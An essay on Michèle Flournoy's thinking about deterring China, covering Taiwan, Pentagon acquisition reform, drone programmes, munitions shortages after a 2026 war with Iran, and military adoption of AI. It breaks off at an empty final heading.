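# Michèle Flournoy on US-China Technology Competition and Deterrence

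## Who Flournoy is and how she thinks China can be deterred

Michèle Flournoy is an American defence strategist and a former under secretary of defense for policy. Since 2020 she has argued, in testimony to Congress and in essays and interviews, that neither the United States nor China wants a war, and that one would most likely begin because Chinese leaders used force after misjudging what the United States could or would do in response. She worries most about Taiwan, a self-governing democracy that the Chinese government claims as its own territory. Successive US governments have deliberately left it unclear whether American troops would fight for the island. To prevent a misjudgment, Flournoy wants the US military to adopt new technology faster and show that an attack would fail or do China too much harm, while American and Chinese officials keep talking to each other.

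She was under secretary in the Obama administration from February 2009 to February 2012. As the defence secretary's principal adviser on policy, she oversaw military plans and led the work on the department's 2012 Strategic Guidance. She had co-founded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a bipartisan think tank, in 2007, according to CNAS's biography, *Michèle Flournoy*. She was its president until 2009, returned as chief executive in 2014 and now chairs its board. In 2017 she co-founded WestExec Advisors, a consultancy, where she is managing partner. WestExec Advisors' profile, *Michèle Flournoy*, also lists a seat on the board of Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor. In the Wilson Center's *Interview with Michèle Flournoy* (2023), she traced her interest in nuclear security to the Cold War threat of nuclear conflict. Her master's thesis at Oxford was on the ethics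 of nuclear deterrence.

### Denial and cost imposition

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack. Deterrence by denial convinces the opponent that an attack would fail, for example because mines have been laid off the landing beach. Deterrence by cost imposition, also called deterrence by punishment, threatens losses, such as wrecked ports, that would outweigh the gains from even a successful attack. Both depend on what the opponent believes. McCallion (2025) explains in *Grand Strategy*, a primer for the think tank Defense Priorities, that the opponent has to perceive both the capability and the will to carry out the threat.

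Flournoy relies on both denial and punishment to deter China and does not rank them. In *How to Prevent a War in Asia*, a 2020 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, she wrote that the United States must be able to stop any Chinese aggression from succeeding. It could do so by denying the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, the ability to achieve its aims, or by imposing consequences so severe that Chinese leaders decided against the act. President Xi Jinping and his advisers would also have to believe that the Americans meant it.

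Nearly all of this concerns conventional forces. At a House Armed Services Committee hearing in January 2020, published as *Department of Defense's Role in Competing with China* (2020), Representative Seth Moulton noted that the United States had 6,184 nuclear warheads and China had 290. He asked whether that advantage had stopped China from building islands in the South China Sea or stealing intellectual property. Flournoy said it had not. In her view, nuclear weapons deter other nuclear weapons and make both sides hesitate before a conflict that could escalate to all-out war. She thought the United States probably already had more than enough of them, and that spending beyond what a safe and effective arsenal required would take money from the conventional forces and new technologies that could prevent a war from starting.

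### How Chinese leaders could come to misjudge

Flournoy's account of how deterrence could fail starts with Chinese weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which US forces assembled near Iraq largely unhindered and then won quickly, the PLA studied how the US fights and invested in ways to frustrate it. The resulting missiles, air defences, and cyber and electronic weapons are meant to keep US forces out of a region or stop them operating there, which military planners call anti-access/area denial (A2/AD). Some of these weapons threaten bases, forces and supply lines, while others threaten battle networks, which are the sensors, communications and computers a military uses to find targets and direct its forces. *DOD's Role in the Competition with China* (Flournoy 2020), her written statement for the hearing, describes a Chinese theory of victory that increasingly relies on crippling those networks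 at the start of a conflict, an approach known as system destruction warfare.

As a result, American commanders can no longer count on controlling the air, the sea or space early in a war. In *Michèle Flournoy on The US-China Strategic Calculus*, an interview with Jordan Schneider for the podcast ChinaTalk, Flournoy said US forces would gain such control, lose it and have to win it back. She warned the House committee that if the United States stayed on its current course, China would probably overtake it in several important military capabilities.

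Deterrence depends on how Chinese leaders see the United States as well as on weapons. In her 2020 essay, Flournoy traced their narrative of American decline to the financial crisis of 2008–9 and listed later events that had reinforced it. The United States had promised a "pivot" to Asia, yet its troop levels there were much the same as a decade earlier. The Trump administration had dropped the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a regional trade agreement negotiated by its predecessor, and had left senior diplomatic posts in the region empty. China had built militarised islands in the South China Sea and met little resistance beyond diplomatic protests and the occasional passage of a US warship. The Chinese also believed that the United States had bungled its response to the pandemic.

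A leader who accepts all this has reason to think that the PLA could keep US forces away, and that a divided, distracted United States might prefer not to come. Flournoy told the House Armed Services Committee that China had been testing how much coercion it could get away with and "pushing the bar higher and higher". Each test that passes without a response makes the next one look safer. In *An Interview with the Honorable Michèle Flournoy*, conducted by Michael Miklaucic in 2021, she feared that Chinese leaders would draw this lesson from Hong Kong, where their crackdown had brought only sanctions. They might expect the same over Taiwan, and she thought they would be wrong. If they acted on that expectation and the United States intervened after all, two nuclear powers would be at war.

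Deterrence depends on what Chinese leaders believe, so new American weapons help only if those leaders know enough about them to change their plans. Flournoy therefore asked for a framework for deciding when to reveal a new capability and when to conceal it. She also wanted clearer signals of American intent. In the interview with Miklaucic, she said China should expect an American and, more importantly, an international response to an unprovoked attack on Taiwan. She thought American officials understood Chinese leaders poorly. During the Cold War, specialists worked full time to understand how Soviet leaders thought, and she saw no comparable effort to learn which consequences Xi and his colleagues fear.

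Flournoy thinks most of the risk of misjudgement lies with China, but not all of it. When Miklaucic asked how the United States might miscalculate, she said Americans rarely consider that question. She said they could mistake a real Chinese warning for bluster, fail to act in time, and then have to respond in haste.

The 2020 essay distinguishes strategic miscalculation from tactical miscalculation. In the strategic kind, Chinese leaders decide to go to war because they misjudge the United States. They conclude that it is in decline, preoccupied at home, short of weapons that work against A2/AD and unsure about defending Taiwan. They then blockade or attack the island sooner rather than later, expecting to present the United States with a *fait accompli* that it would have to accept.

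The tactical kind is an error about the effect of a particular military move. By Flournoy's account, Chinese plans for an attack on Taiwan include early cyberattacks on the power grids around important military bases in the United States, to keep American forces from leaving for Asia. These grids also supply hospitals and emergency services, so the attacks would probably kill civilians. The planners expect the damage and chaos to keep the United States out of the war, but Flournoy expects the deaths to harden a president's resolve and bring it in faster. A larger or better-armed US fleet would do little to correct this mistake, because it concerns how Americans would react. She would correct it by telling Chinese officials directly, which is one reason she wants regular talks.

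### The 72-hour example

In the best-known passage of her written statement of January 2020, Flournoy asked what US forces would need to credibly threaten to sink 300 of a rival's ships in 72 hours, counting warships, submarines and merchant vessels. For comparison, retired Rear Admiral Michael McDevitt, who testified beside her, said that China had launched or commissioned over 130 modern warships able to operate far from home. He roughly estimated that the whole Chinese navy would have about 420 ships in 2035.

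Five months later, in *Foreign Affairs*, she defined the target by location instead of number. She imagined a US military able to threaten all of China's military vessels, submarines and merchant ships in the South China Sea, again within 72 hours. Chinese leaders facing that threat, she wrote, might think twice before blockading or invading Taiwan.

In her statement, she called this "an illustrative example", said there were undoubtedly other approaches, and asked the Department of Defense to think through and wargame a whole set of them. At the hearing, she said she was not suggesting that the United States sink the Chinese fleet in a day. She wanted American officials to be able to tell Chinese leaders that an act of aggression meant "putting your entire fleet at risk immediately".

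Flournoy also used the example to argue for a different way to measure military strength. The US Navy then had a goal of 355 ships, and she told the House Armed Services Committee that such targets were "the metrics of the past". She would instead ask what result US forces could achieve, on what scale and how quickly. A ship count would miss some ways to achieve such results because they add no ships to the fleet. In the near term, the Air Force could arm its B-2 bombers with a Navy weapon, the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM). Later, the Army or the Marine Corps could spread long-range missiles across the region, outside the area that Chinese weapons threaten most.

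Flournoy's threat to sink China's ships works by denial or by imposing costs, depending on which ships it covers. An army invading Taiwan has to cross the sea, so a credible threat to sink the vessels carrying it is a threat to make the invasion fail. Flournoy's threat also covers merchant ships and the rest of the fleet, and this broader threat is about cost. She wanted Chinese leaders to wonder whether an attack was "worth putting their entire fleet at risk", and when Moulton asked what would deter China, she spoke of finding ways to "impose costs on China" and cited the threat to the fleet as her example. The South China Sea version relies even more on cost, since a ship there may have no part in an attack on Taiwan.

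In the interview with Schneider, Flournoy described something closer to denial. She said a president facing a Chinese attack should have options other than striking the homeland of a nuclear power, such as threatening the forces on their way to take Taiwan or to intimidate a partner in the South China Sea. The United States could then defeat the operation without bombing the mainland.

### Two time frames, and "places, not bases"

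Flournoy's January 2020 statement calls for deterrence both over the next five to ten years and in the long term, from ten years on. She thought the risk of miscalculation would be greatest in the first ten years, because the United States had announced the force it wanted but had not yet bought and deployed it. An opponent could therefore see that US forces were going to improve but had not done so yet.

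New weapons take too long to help much in the interim, but new uses for existing weapons can help. Her standard example is the bomber armed with a Navy missile. She wanted to keep the Strategic Capabilities Office, the Pentagon organisation that adapts weapons in this way, from being absorbed into an agency that works on longer timescales. In the long term, she expects new technology to change the balance: unmanned systems, networks that keep working under attack, and artificial intelligence that helps commanders decide faster. To get there, she asked the military services to write and test operational concepts, which are plans for how forces would fight that show what equipment and training they need. She also asked Congress to forgo some additional ships, aircraft and tanks to pay for the technology, and she called for changes in how the Pentagon buys and hires. She kept to this two-part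 plan in her March 2022 testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which Georgia Tech (2022) summarises as a near-term effort to strengthen deterrence, particularly of China, and a long-term plan to preserve it.

The 2020 essay describes the A2/AD threat as rings that roughly follow two chains of islands. The first runs from the Kuril Islands through Japan and Taiwan to the northern Philippines and Borneo, and anything inside it is highly vulnerable to Chinese attack. The second lies further east and includes the Mariana Islands, where the danger is lower. Because the PLA knows in advance where any large permanent base inside the inner ring is, Flournoy's principle for that zone is "places, not bases". Submarines, unmanned underwater vehicles, air units and small groups of marines or soldiers would move between temporary sites, so that Chinese planners could not be sure where to aim.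 The United States would keep and fortify its large bases beyond the outer ring, using them for supply and staging.

The principle works only if other governments agree to it, because most of the places are on their territory. She also wants allies to help with temporary bases and resupply, and their own missiles would mean an attacker could expect fire from more directions. She wanted the Pentagon to assess candidly what each partner could contribute and then draw up a multiyear plan for each. A cheap first step would be to share software that uses AI to combine unclassified data and track ships and aircraft, so that a small coastal state could see what was happening in its own waters.

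Allies also affect how China judges American will. A Chinese leader has more to fear from a coalition than from the United States alone, and public quarrels between allies make a coalition seem less likely. For this reason Flournoy criticised the Trump administration in 2020 for pressing South Korea and Japan to pay more for hosting US troops. But she did not want countries in the region to have to choose sides. They trade heavily with China, and she told the House committee that they would not sign up to "a virtual Berlin Wall" across the Indo-Pacific.

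That January, Flournoy told Congress that the competition with China was economic, technological, political and ideological as well as military, and that the technology race was the primary contest. She thought the most important thing the United States could do was to invest at home in research, education and infrastructure and to welcome foreign talent. She opposed a wholesale separation of the two economies and favoured narrow measures to protect sensitive technology. In her view, China would also remain a partner on matters such as climate change and the spread of nuclear weapons.

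### The 2022 warning about Taiwan

In 2020 Flournoy had spoken of a dangerous decade, but by 2022 she thought there was less time. *Time Is Running Out to Defend Taiwan* (2022), which she wrote with Michael Brown, also for *Foreign Affairs*, places the greatest danger between 2024 and 2027. Brown had directed the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology.

Their reasoning starts with Xi, who regards unification with Taiwan as part of his legacy and intends to achieve it while he is in power, by force if necessary. In September 2022 he was occupied with COVID-19, a slowing economy and a Communist Party congress at which he hoped to win a third term. Once those had passed, they wrote, he might consider an attack within the next five years. He could do so because political and economic pressure on Taiwan had not brought about unification, or because he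 thought his chances would only get worse, since the most promising US capabilities against China would not be ready until the 2030s.

The second motive adds to Flournoy's 2020 argument, in which the danger was that Chinese leaders would underestimate the United States. Here, Xi might judge future American strength accurately and attack early because of it. Better weapons in the 2030s cannot deter a leader who means to act before they arrive, and announcing them may even hurry him. This makes the interim part of her plan the urgent one, and the essay's proposals are mostly things the Pentagon could do with weapons it had or could get quickly.

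Flournoy and Brown wanted one senior official to be accountable for deterrence in the near term. They also called for cheap autonomous systems. Flournoy had told Schneider that US forces will always be outnumbered so close to the Chinese coast, and unmanned craft can make up some of the difference without sending 5,000 people into range on an aircraft carrier. Flournoy and Brown also wanted to put antiship missiles on bombers, an idea she had described to Congress in 2020. Their last proposal was to arm Taiwan faster. Flournoy had long assumed that China would try to block American reinforcements from the first day of a war, and weapons already on the island would not have to get past Chinese forces.

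## The 2021 essay on the US military's edge

In an April 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Flournoy examined why the Pentagon was so slow to make the changes she had called for. CNAS's *America's Military Risks Losing Its Edge* (2021) reprints the essay's opening. She argued that the Pentagon had not kept up with changes in American strategy. In 2012 the Defense Department announced that it would stop sizing its forces for long operations like those in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2018 the Trump administration's National Defense Strategy ranked competition between states above terrorism, with a particular focus on China. Yet the department's training, purchasing, hiring and basing had changed little. If that continued, she wrote, the US military risked losing its edge over rival great powers "within a decade".

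Flournoy expected the pandemic to put pressure on defence spending. She did not ask for a larger budget and thought the Pentagon could keep its edge by spending the same money differently.

### How much of her evidence a reader can check

Flournoy's most serious evidence comes from the Pentagon's own war games, which she wrote "reportedly show" that the forces it planned to buy could not deter or defeat Chinese aggression in the future. She told Jordan Schneider in an interview that players in such games take the programme of record, which is everything the Pentagon already plans to fund, project it over the next decade and fight China with it, and that the United States loses its edge. This result is a forecast about one set of plans, and different plans could change it. The games are not public, so readers cannot examine the scenarios, the assumptions about each side's weapons or the number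 of times each game was played. In *America Is Not Ready for a War With China*, the political scientist Michael Beckley (2021) cited a former Pentagon official who said in 2019 that US forces routinely lose such games badly. His evidence is also second-hand and may come from some of the same games.

Her second piece of evidence was that the armed services' new operational concepts were "still mostly in a Power-Point stage". She was reporting this as an insider. She named subjects the services were working on, such as coordinating long-range strikes and supplying scattered forces, but didn't describe any concept in detail.

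The third was that successful prototypes rarely reach production. She cited an estimate by Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, that AFWERX, the service's technology scout, had brought in 2,300 companies over three years. She said few such efforts had crossed the "valley of death", the gap between a working prototype and a funded programme to produce it at scale. She gave no figure for how many of the companies won production contracts.

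Flournoy blamed incentives more than individuals. Officials avoid mistakes because mistakes hurt their careers. Senior leaders usually move on after two or three years, too soon to change the habits of more than 730,000 civilians and 1.3 million active-duty troops. Members of Congress protect existing programmes that employ people in their districts, which leaves little money for new ones.

### Concepts before equipment

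Flournoy's first remedy was to work out how US forces would fight before deciding what they should buy. Her example was the tank. The British introduced it in the First World War, but it had no major impact until the Second, when the Germans used blitzkrieg, a method that combined tanks with mechanised infantry and close air support, to break through Allied lines.

Flournoy thought attrition, in which the side that inflicts greater losses wins, was an outdated concept. Outnumbered US forces could not count on winning that way near China, so she wanted plans to disrupt China's ability to find and target them while threatening its most important forces. Cyberattacks, jamming and swarms of drones could blind or confuse Chinese surveillance. This approach gives planners a reason to buy large numbers of cheap drones, whereas they would be more likely to ask for newer versions of the same ships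 if they started from the existing fleet.

To produce such concepts, Flournoy proposed that senior leaders let rival ideas compete, including ideas from junior officers, and then test the best in war games and field exercises. In her 2020 testimony, she had said that some members of Congress wanted a clearer case before funding experimental systems, but the services couldn't make that case until they had some of the systems to experiment with. She asked Congress to accept the risk and fund small numbers of them.

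### Buying by mission, and the extra aircraft carrier

Her second remedy concerned legacy platforms, the established ships, aircraft and tanks already in the budget. Flournoy wanted the Pentagon to ask how best to control the air, and then compare fighters with every other way of doing it, rather than ask which new fighter should replace an old one, as it tends to do. She called her approach portfolio management, in which officials choose the mix of capabilities for each mission that gives the best result at an acceptable cost and risk.

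In her testimony, Flournoy put the trade-off as a question: "Where is the knee in the curve?" The curve plots military value against the number of platforms, and the knee is the point after which another platform adds less than the same money would add elsewhere. She gave Congress the example of one more aircraft carrier, whose price might instead cover electric weapons to defend ships, drones for surveillance, refuelling and electronic warfare, and new long-range weapons that can get through Chinese defences.

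If a navy has ten equally useful carriers, an eleventh makes the fleet 10 per cent more useful. The technologies are a better purchase if they improve each of the existing ten by more than that. With twenty carriers, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. The threat from A2/AD weapons strengthens the case for the technologies, because an extra carrier adds less if it cannot safely approach the fight, while better defences and longer-range weapons help every ship that carries them.

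Flournoy offered no prices or estimates of effectiveness, and the answer depends on both. New technology may also arrive late or fail, whereas the Navy knows what a carrier can do. Carriers also have uses outside a war with China. Beckley observed that regional commanders keep asking for large ships because these ships can handle many peacetime missions. Flournoy did not want to scrap the existing force. She told Schneider the choice was about giving up some quantity "at the margin" to pay for technology that would help the rest survive.

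### Crossing the valley of death

The testimony also describes a small AI company caught in the valley of death. In fiscal year 2019 the company wins a competition run by SOFWERX, which scouts technology for US Special Operations Command. The Army wants the product and includes a competition to buy it at scale in its budget request for fiscal 2021. That year began in October 2020, so even a company that won on the last day of fiscal 2019 would have to pay its engineers for twelve months before any of the Army's money became available. A company that won at the start of fiscal 2019 would wait almost two years. Either company could still lose the production contract to a competitor.

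Flournoy proposed bridge funds to keep such companies going. In the 2021 version of the proposal, the under secretary for research and engineering would manage the money and the military services would compete for it.

Eric Lofgren, who writes the Acquisition Talk blog and co-hosted the interview with Schneider, suggested that a bridge fund might only push the valley of death "a little bit to the right". A company would run out of money a year later because the Pentagon still had no good way to move funds towards things that worked. Flournoy conceded much of his point, replying that "You need both." A bridge fund suits a company that already has a military user willing to pay for its product and is only waiting for the budget cycle, but it cannot create a buyer. For the rest, she wanted Congress to let portfolio managers shift money from failing projects to successful ones and report back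 afterwards.

She had two further proposals to narrow the valley. One was for the defence secretary to announce a few "big bets", areas in which the department would invest billions of dollars over five years. These could include battle networks that keep working under attack, autonomous systems and supplies for scattered forces. Spending on such technologies had varied from year to year and was spread across many accounts, so private investors could not tell whether there would be a market. A public commitment would give them a reason to invest.

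The other was to develop software and similar technology in short cycles. The Pentagon normally specifies a weapon's performance in full before anyone builds it, which takes years. Flournoy accepted that major hardware such as a bomber could follow a different process from software. But she thought full specification in advance was hopeless for AI or robotics, where engineers learn what is possible by building a version, giving it to troops and correcting it. Some early versions will fail, and she argued that officials should accept those failures in development, where they do less harm, so that troops do not meet them in combat.

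### Specialist buyers, technical staff and a lesson in incentives

Congress had already given the Pentagon legal powers to buy technology quickly, but most acquisition officials were not using them. Flournoy told Schneider that she had arrived at the Pentagon in the 1990s wanting to change the whole buying system but had come to think that was hopeless. She instead proposed a small corps of specialists, the "Green Berets" of technology acquisition, with their own training, performance measures and career paths.

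The department also needed more people who understood the technology. By her account, hiring took 150 days on average and a security clearance could take years. She proposed a digital corps and temporary tours of duty for engineers from private companies. She also thought the armed forces wasted talent they already had. She told Schneider that about two-thirds of each graduating class at the service academies had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but that the services then gave them unrelated work and warned those who wanted to be technologists that this would end their careers.

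She argued that none of this would last unless the Pentagon rewarded people for behaving differently. When she was under secretary, she offered every employee two weeks of training a year. Supervisors nodded, but they sent in few requests and explained why it could not be done. She then ruled that no supervisor could receive the highest performance rating unless their office met the training requirement. Hundreds of requests arrived within weeks. The story supports her point about incentives, though on a small scale. She controlled the ratings in her own office, while a manager of a major weapons programme also has to satisfy a military service, contractors and Congress.

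### Beckley's alternative

Beckley's essay came out in the same magazine two months after Flournoy's and relied less on new technology. He proposed a "high-tech 'minefield'" of missile launchers, armed drones and sensors, placed in advance at sea and on allied territory near China. The United States could put them on barges, converted merchant ships and almost anything else that floats or flies, without waiting for new platforms. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would only have to stop China from seizing and holding the island. Many scattered launchers would suit that task and be harder to destroy in a surprise attack than a few carriers and air bases.

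This is deterrence by denial, and it overlaps with Flournoy's plan to use existing weapons in new ways. Flournoy and Beckley differ more over why the Pentagon had not already acted. Flournoy stressed its purchasing, hiring and incentives. Beckley blamed the many missions presidents had given the military, from disaster relief to drug enforcement. Those missions keep large ships and aircraft busy around the world, and operations and maintenance had grown from 28 per cent of the Pentagon's budget in 1986 to 41 per cent. He wanted the president to cut missions first, because he thought that otherwise even better acquisition officers would be told to buy the wrong equipment.

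His minefield depends on allies agreeing to host it. Some evidence suggests that Chinese leaders would take it seriously. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026) quotes a Pentagon report according to which Beijing expressed "heightened concern" in 2024 over US deployments of mid-range and anti-ship missiles to the Philippines. That concern does not prove that the missiles would deter an attack.

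### Replicator and the reforms that followed

In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, launched Replicator, the clearest test of whether the Pentagon could field new technology at scale. It aimed to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in combat, by August 2025. The Pentagon allocated about $500 million to it in fiscal 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024). Inkstick reported that Replicator used existing legal powers and commercial partners instead of a traditional acquisition programme. This was close to the approach Flournoy had recommended. The products chosen included the Switchblade 600, an attack drone that destroys itself on impact.

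Replicator missed its target. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that T.S. Allen, who had directed the programme, said his team had helped supply "hundreds of drones to warfighters" by the time he left in the summer of 2025, and suggested that thousands more were on contract. The exact number is classified. The Congressional Research Service also put the result in the hundreds, according to Responsible Statecraft, which described technical faults and trouble integrating the systems. Supporters quoted by The Washington Times (2025) thought that changing how the department buys was the more important aim and that Replicator had achieved it. By Flournoy's standard of getting equipment to troops at scale, a few hundred drones in two years is a weak result, though better than a prototype with no buyer.

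The second Trump administration has gone further with cheap drones. Its Drone Dominance programme will spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. According to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, successive rounds will cut suppliers from 12 to five, raise orders from 30,000 drones to 150,000 and lower the price per drone from $5,000 to $2,300. The programme closely resembles one of Flournoy's big bets, with a public sum and a schedule from which manufacturers can tell how large the market will be. But drones at that price usually have a short range, so in the Pacific US forces would first have to get them close to the fight.

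The Pentagon has also changed its buying rules in ways she had urged. In August 2025 it began to dismantle its joint requirements process, and in November Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would take charge of groups of related programmes. In 2026 the administration signed framework agreements with manufacturers to expand missile production. It is too early to judge these reforms by their results. Munitions take two to four years to arrive after the Pentagon signs a contract, according to *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

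### Missile stocks after the war with Iran

In her 2020 testimony, Flournoy warned that "an avoidable conflict in the Middle East" would distract the Pentagon from China. The war with Iran that began in February 2026 also used up weapons that a war with China would require. The table combines CSIS estimates of how much of each stock US forces had used with projections of when it would recover. CSIS analysts Mark Cancian and Chris Park made the projections in May, in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. Most of the usage figures come from a November update, summarised in J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026).

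| Weapon | Purpose | Share of pre-war stock used | Projected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Ground-launched missile defence | About two-thirds | After May 2029 |
| THAAD | Ground-launched defence against ballistic missiles | About half | End of 2029 |
| Standard Missiles | Ship-launched missile defence | About a third | Early 2029 |
| Tomahawk | Long-range strikes from ships and submarines | About a third | Late 2030 |
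| JASSM | Long-range strikes from aircraft | About a third | By mid-2027 |

Actual inventories are classified, and estimates vary. In July, Army Times (2026) reported a CSIS estimate that THAAD stocks had fallen by 38 per cent. The recovery dates may also slip, because they predate some of the use of Patriot missiles.

The shortages have already limited what the United States can do. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026), the Pentagon moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, and President Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran in July because of a lack of interceptors. In Asia, the same interceptors would protect the bases and allies that Flournoy's plan relies on. None of the missile-defence stocks in the table will recover before 2029, after the 2024 to 2027 window in which she and Brown thought an attack on Taiwan most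 likely.

The war worsened an existing munitions shortage. CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* concludes that the US military had for years lacked enough munitions for a long war with China. *Six Reasons* partly explains the shortage in terms Flournoy would recognise. The services have often cut munitions to pay for ships and aircraft, which serve in plain view for 30 years while missiles sit in bunkers. The Pentagon bought an average of only 86 Tomahawks a year over the decade before the 2027 budget, which requests 785.

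Her diagnosis therefore holds up better than her remedies. She was right that platforms crowd out other spending, but the 2021 essay concentrates on emerging technology and does not ask for larger stocks of existing missiles. Her assumption about money is also out of date. The administration has asked for a $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027, and CSIS now considers time a bigger constraint than funding. The war left one part of her near-term plan largely intact, because US forces used few or no LRASMs, the anti-ship missiles she wanted to put on bombers. However, CSIS expects that a war with a major naval power would exhaust the stock quickly.

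### The military balance in 2026

Flournoy's forecast runs until 2031 and assumed that the Pentagon would stay on its 2021 course. The Pentagon has since partly changed course, so if the United States still has its edge in 2031, that could mean either that she was wrong or that the Pentagon took her advice.

So far the balance has moved in the direction she feared. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, scores countries' power in Asia out of 100. *China closes military gap with US, reshaping balance of power in Asia* (Ng, 2026) reports that the institute's 2026 index puts the United States 5.3 points ahead of China, down from 6.7 a year earlier and the smallest lead since the index began in 2018. The index covers power in general, so it is weak evidence about who would win a war. Lowy's researchers attributed the change more to American missteps than to Chinese advances and described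 the United States as "distracted and disengaged in Asia". Flournoy worries that this impression could lead Beijing to misjudge American will.

Assessments of China's forces describe both strengths and weaknesses. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, describes civilian ferries that can launch amphibious armoured vehicles, dozens of hardened air bases and a fast-growing missile force. These are preparations for landing troops and keeping US forces away. But Cancian and Park note that China has no recent combat experience and performed poorly in its last war, against Vietnam in 1979. They think the skill US forces have shown in recent operations may preserve deterrence until missile stocks recover. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, devote a chapter to how an opponent could exploit the PLA's weaknesses. This evidence suggests that the American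 lead has shrunk, but not that it has gone.

A harder problem for Flournoy is that faster adoption may not restore the US military's edge. Paul Scharre (2026) argues that the United States once had long leads in stealth and precision-guided weapons but will have no such advantage in drones and AI, because affordable versions are spreading to smaller states and armed groups. If he is right, the Pentagon could carry out every reform in the 2021 essay and still only keep up. Flournoy's tank example suggests one answer. France and Britain also had tanks in 1940, but Germany beat them in France with a better idea of how to use its own. On that view, her first remedy is the most valuable, and she wrote in 2021 that it had barely got beyond slides.

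## AI and semiconductors in the competition with China

Scharre's doubt that the United States can keep a long technological lead matters most for AI, because Flournoy expects so much from it. In *AI Is Already at War* (Flournoy 2023), she urged the Pentagon to adopt AI faster while strengthening its safeguards. The United States might lead the world in AI research, she wrote, but its government struggled to use the results. She published the essay in *Foreign Affairs* and also submitted it to the Senate, which was then considering how to regulate the AI industry.

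### What AI would do in a war over Taiwan

Much of the military AI Flournoy describes is used for office work. The Air Force was beginning to use it to work out how another squadron of F-35 fighters would affect its bases, personnel and budget. Other programs predict when a ship or jet will need maintenance. Intelligence analysts use software that finds tanks or missile launchers in thousands of hours of video, usually within minutes.

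Flournoy expects AI to help commanders in combat understand what is happening and decide what to do before the enemy can respond. If China jammed or attacked US communications, software could reroute information between sensors, commanders and weapons. AI could also let one person direct many drones. A fighter pilot might use a swarm to overwhelm an enemy's radar, and a submarine commander might send underwater drones to look for mines.

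Her main example is Taiwan, where US forces would be outnumbered. She says only that cheap drones "could compensate somewhat" for that disadvantage. Software that reroutes information would help against the Chinese plan to cripple US battle networks at the start of a war.

That last use is difficult because most military AI works only while it is connected to the internet, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. The Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it cannot build them into weapons or the equipment troops carry. An enemy that cut the connection would disable the AI just when US forces needed it to keep their networks running. In March 2026 the Army announced Project ARIA to develop AI that works with poor communications or none, but the project is at an early stage.

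Flournoy also thought AI could reduce the risk of miscalculation. Intelligence agencies could train a language model on Chinese leaders' speeches and writings, and on US intelligence reports about them, and then ask it when Xi would be willing to use force against Taiwan. She said analysts would need to see the sources behind its answers and be confident that it was not inventing them. Even then, they would have little to test its answers against, because Xi has never ordered such an attack and leaders give speeches to persuade people rather than to reveal their plans.

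Two of the essay's examples come from companies that Flournoy discloses she has advised. Shield AI made a small drone that flew itself through a building during a special operations exercise and showed the team which rooms were occupied. Rhombus Power supplied software that helps US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces, detect movements of nuclear-armed missiles. When the consultancy Teneo interviewed her in 2021, it disclosed her seat on Booz Allen Hamilton's board and its own partnership with WestExec. Osher at Dartmouth's notice for a lecture she gave in August, *Is AI Leading Us Toward a More Dangerous World Disorder?* (2026), also lists her seat on the board of Amida Technology Solutions.

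Flournoy urges the Pentagon to buy commercial technology faster while working with companies that could profit if it does. Progressive critics objected to her ties to contractors in late 2020, when Joe Biden was considering her for defence secretary. She has disclosed the ties but does not appear to have published a detailed reply. The ties do not make her argument wrong, but readers cannot check how well either product worked, so these two examples deserve less weight than evidence from people who do not stand to profit.

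### Does the first military to adopt AI pull ahead?

Flournoy's boldest claim is that the first military to build AI into its operations at scale will "reap exponential advances". She compares this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The comparison is loose, because transistors can be counted and their doubling time is known, while she offers no countable measure of military power and no doubling time for it. She lists benefits such as faster decisions and sturdier networks, but these would compound only if each gain made the next one easier. That could happen if, for example, units that used AI collected data that improved the next version, though the essay doesn't explain how the gains would compound.

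Evidence from 2026 supports Flournoy's emphasis on adoption, but does not show that the first adopter stays ahead. The Cipher Brief cites estimates that Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to seven months, and argues that this lead means little militarily because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them faster and connects them to command systems. If drones and AI spread as widely as Scharre expects, others may catch up with the first adopter.

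China's military, the PLA, describes its modernisation as moving from machinery to information networks and then to AI, a stage it calls "intelligentization". In *China's AI Arsenal*, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) examine how quickly the PLA is pursuing that stage. Their research centre at Georgetown University has also studied 2,857 notices of AI-related Chinese defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. The notices show that the PLA is buying a lot of AI, but they don't prove that the systems work or that troops use them.

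The Pentagon has adopted AI quickly in some areas and slowly in others. Its research chief, Emil Michael, has said that the department historically used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* describes the department as "stuck in experimentation mode" even where AI has proven results. Yet an official quoted in *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, said the Pentagon had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The military's Maven system used AI to analyse intelligence and suggest targets in the war with Iran. Software for offices and headquarters can evidently arrive quickly.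 But Estes said most programmes get stuck between the prototype and the point where troops trust it, because battlefield AI needs clean data, clear authority and a connection to systems that weren't designed for it.

### The argument against a pause

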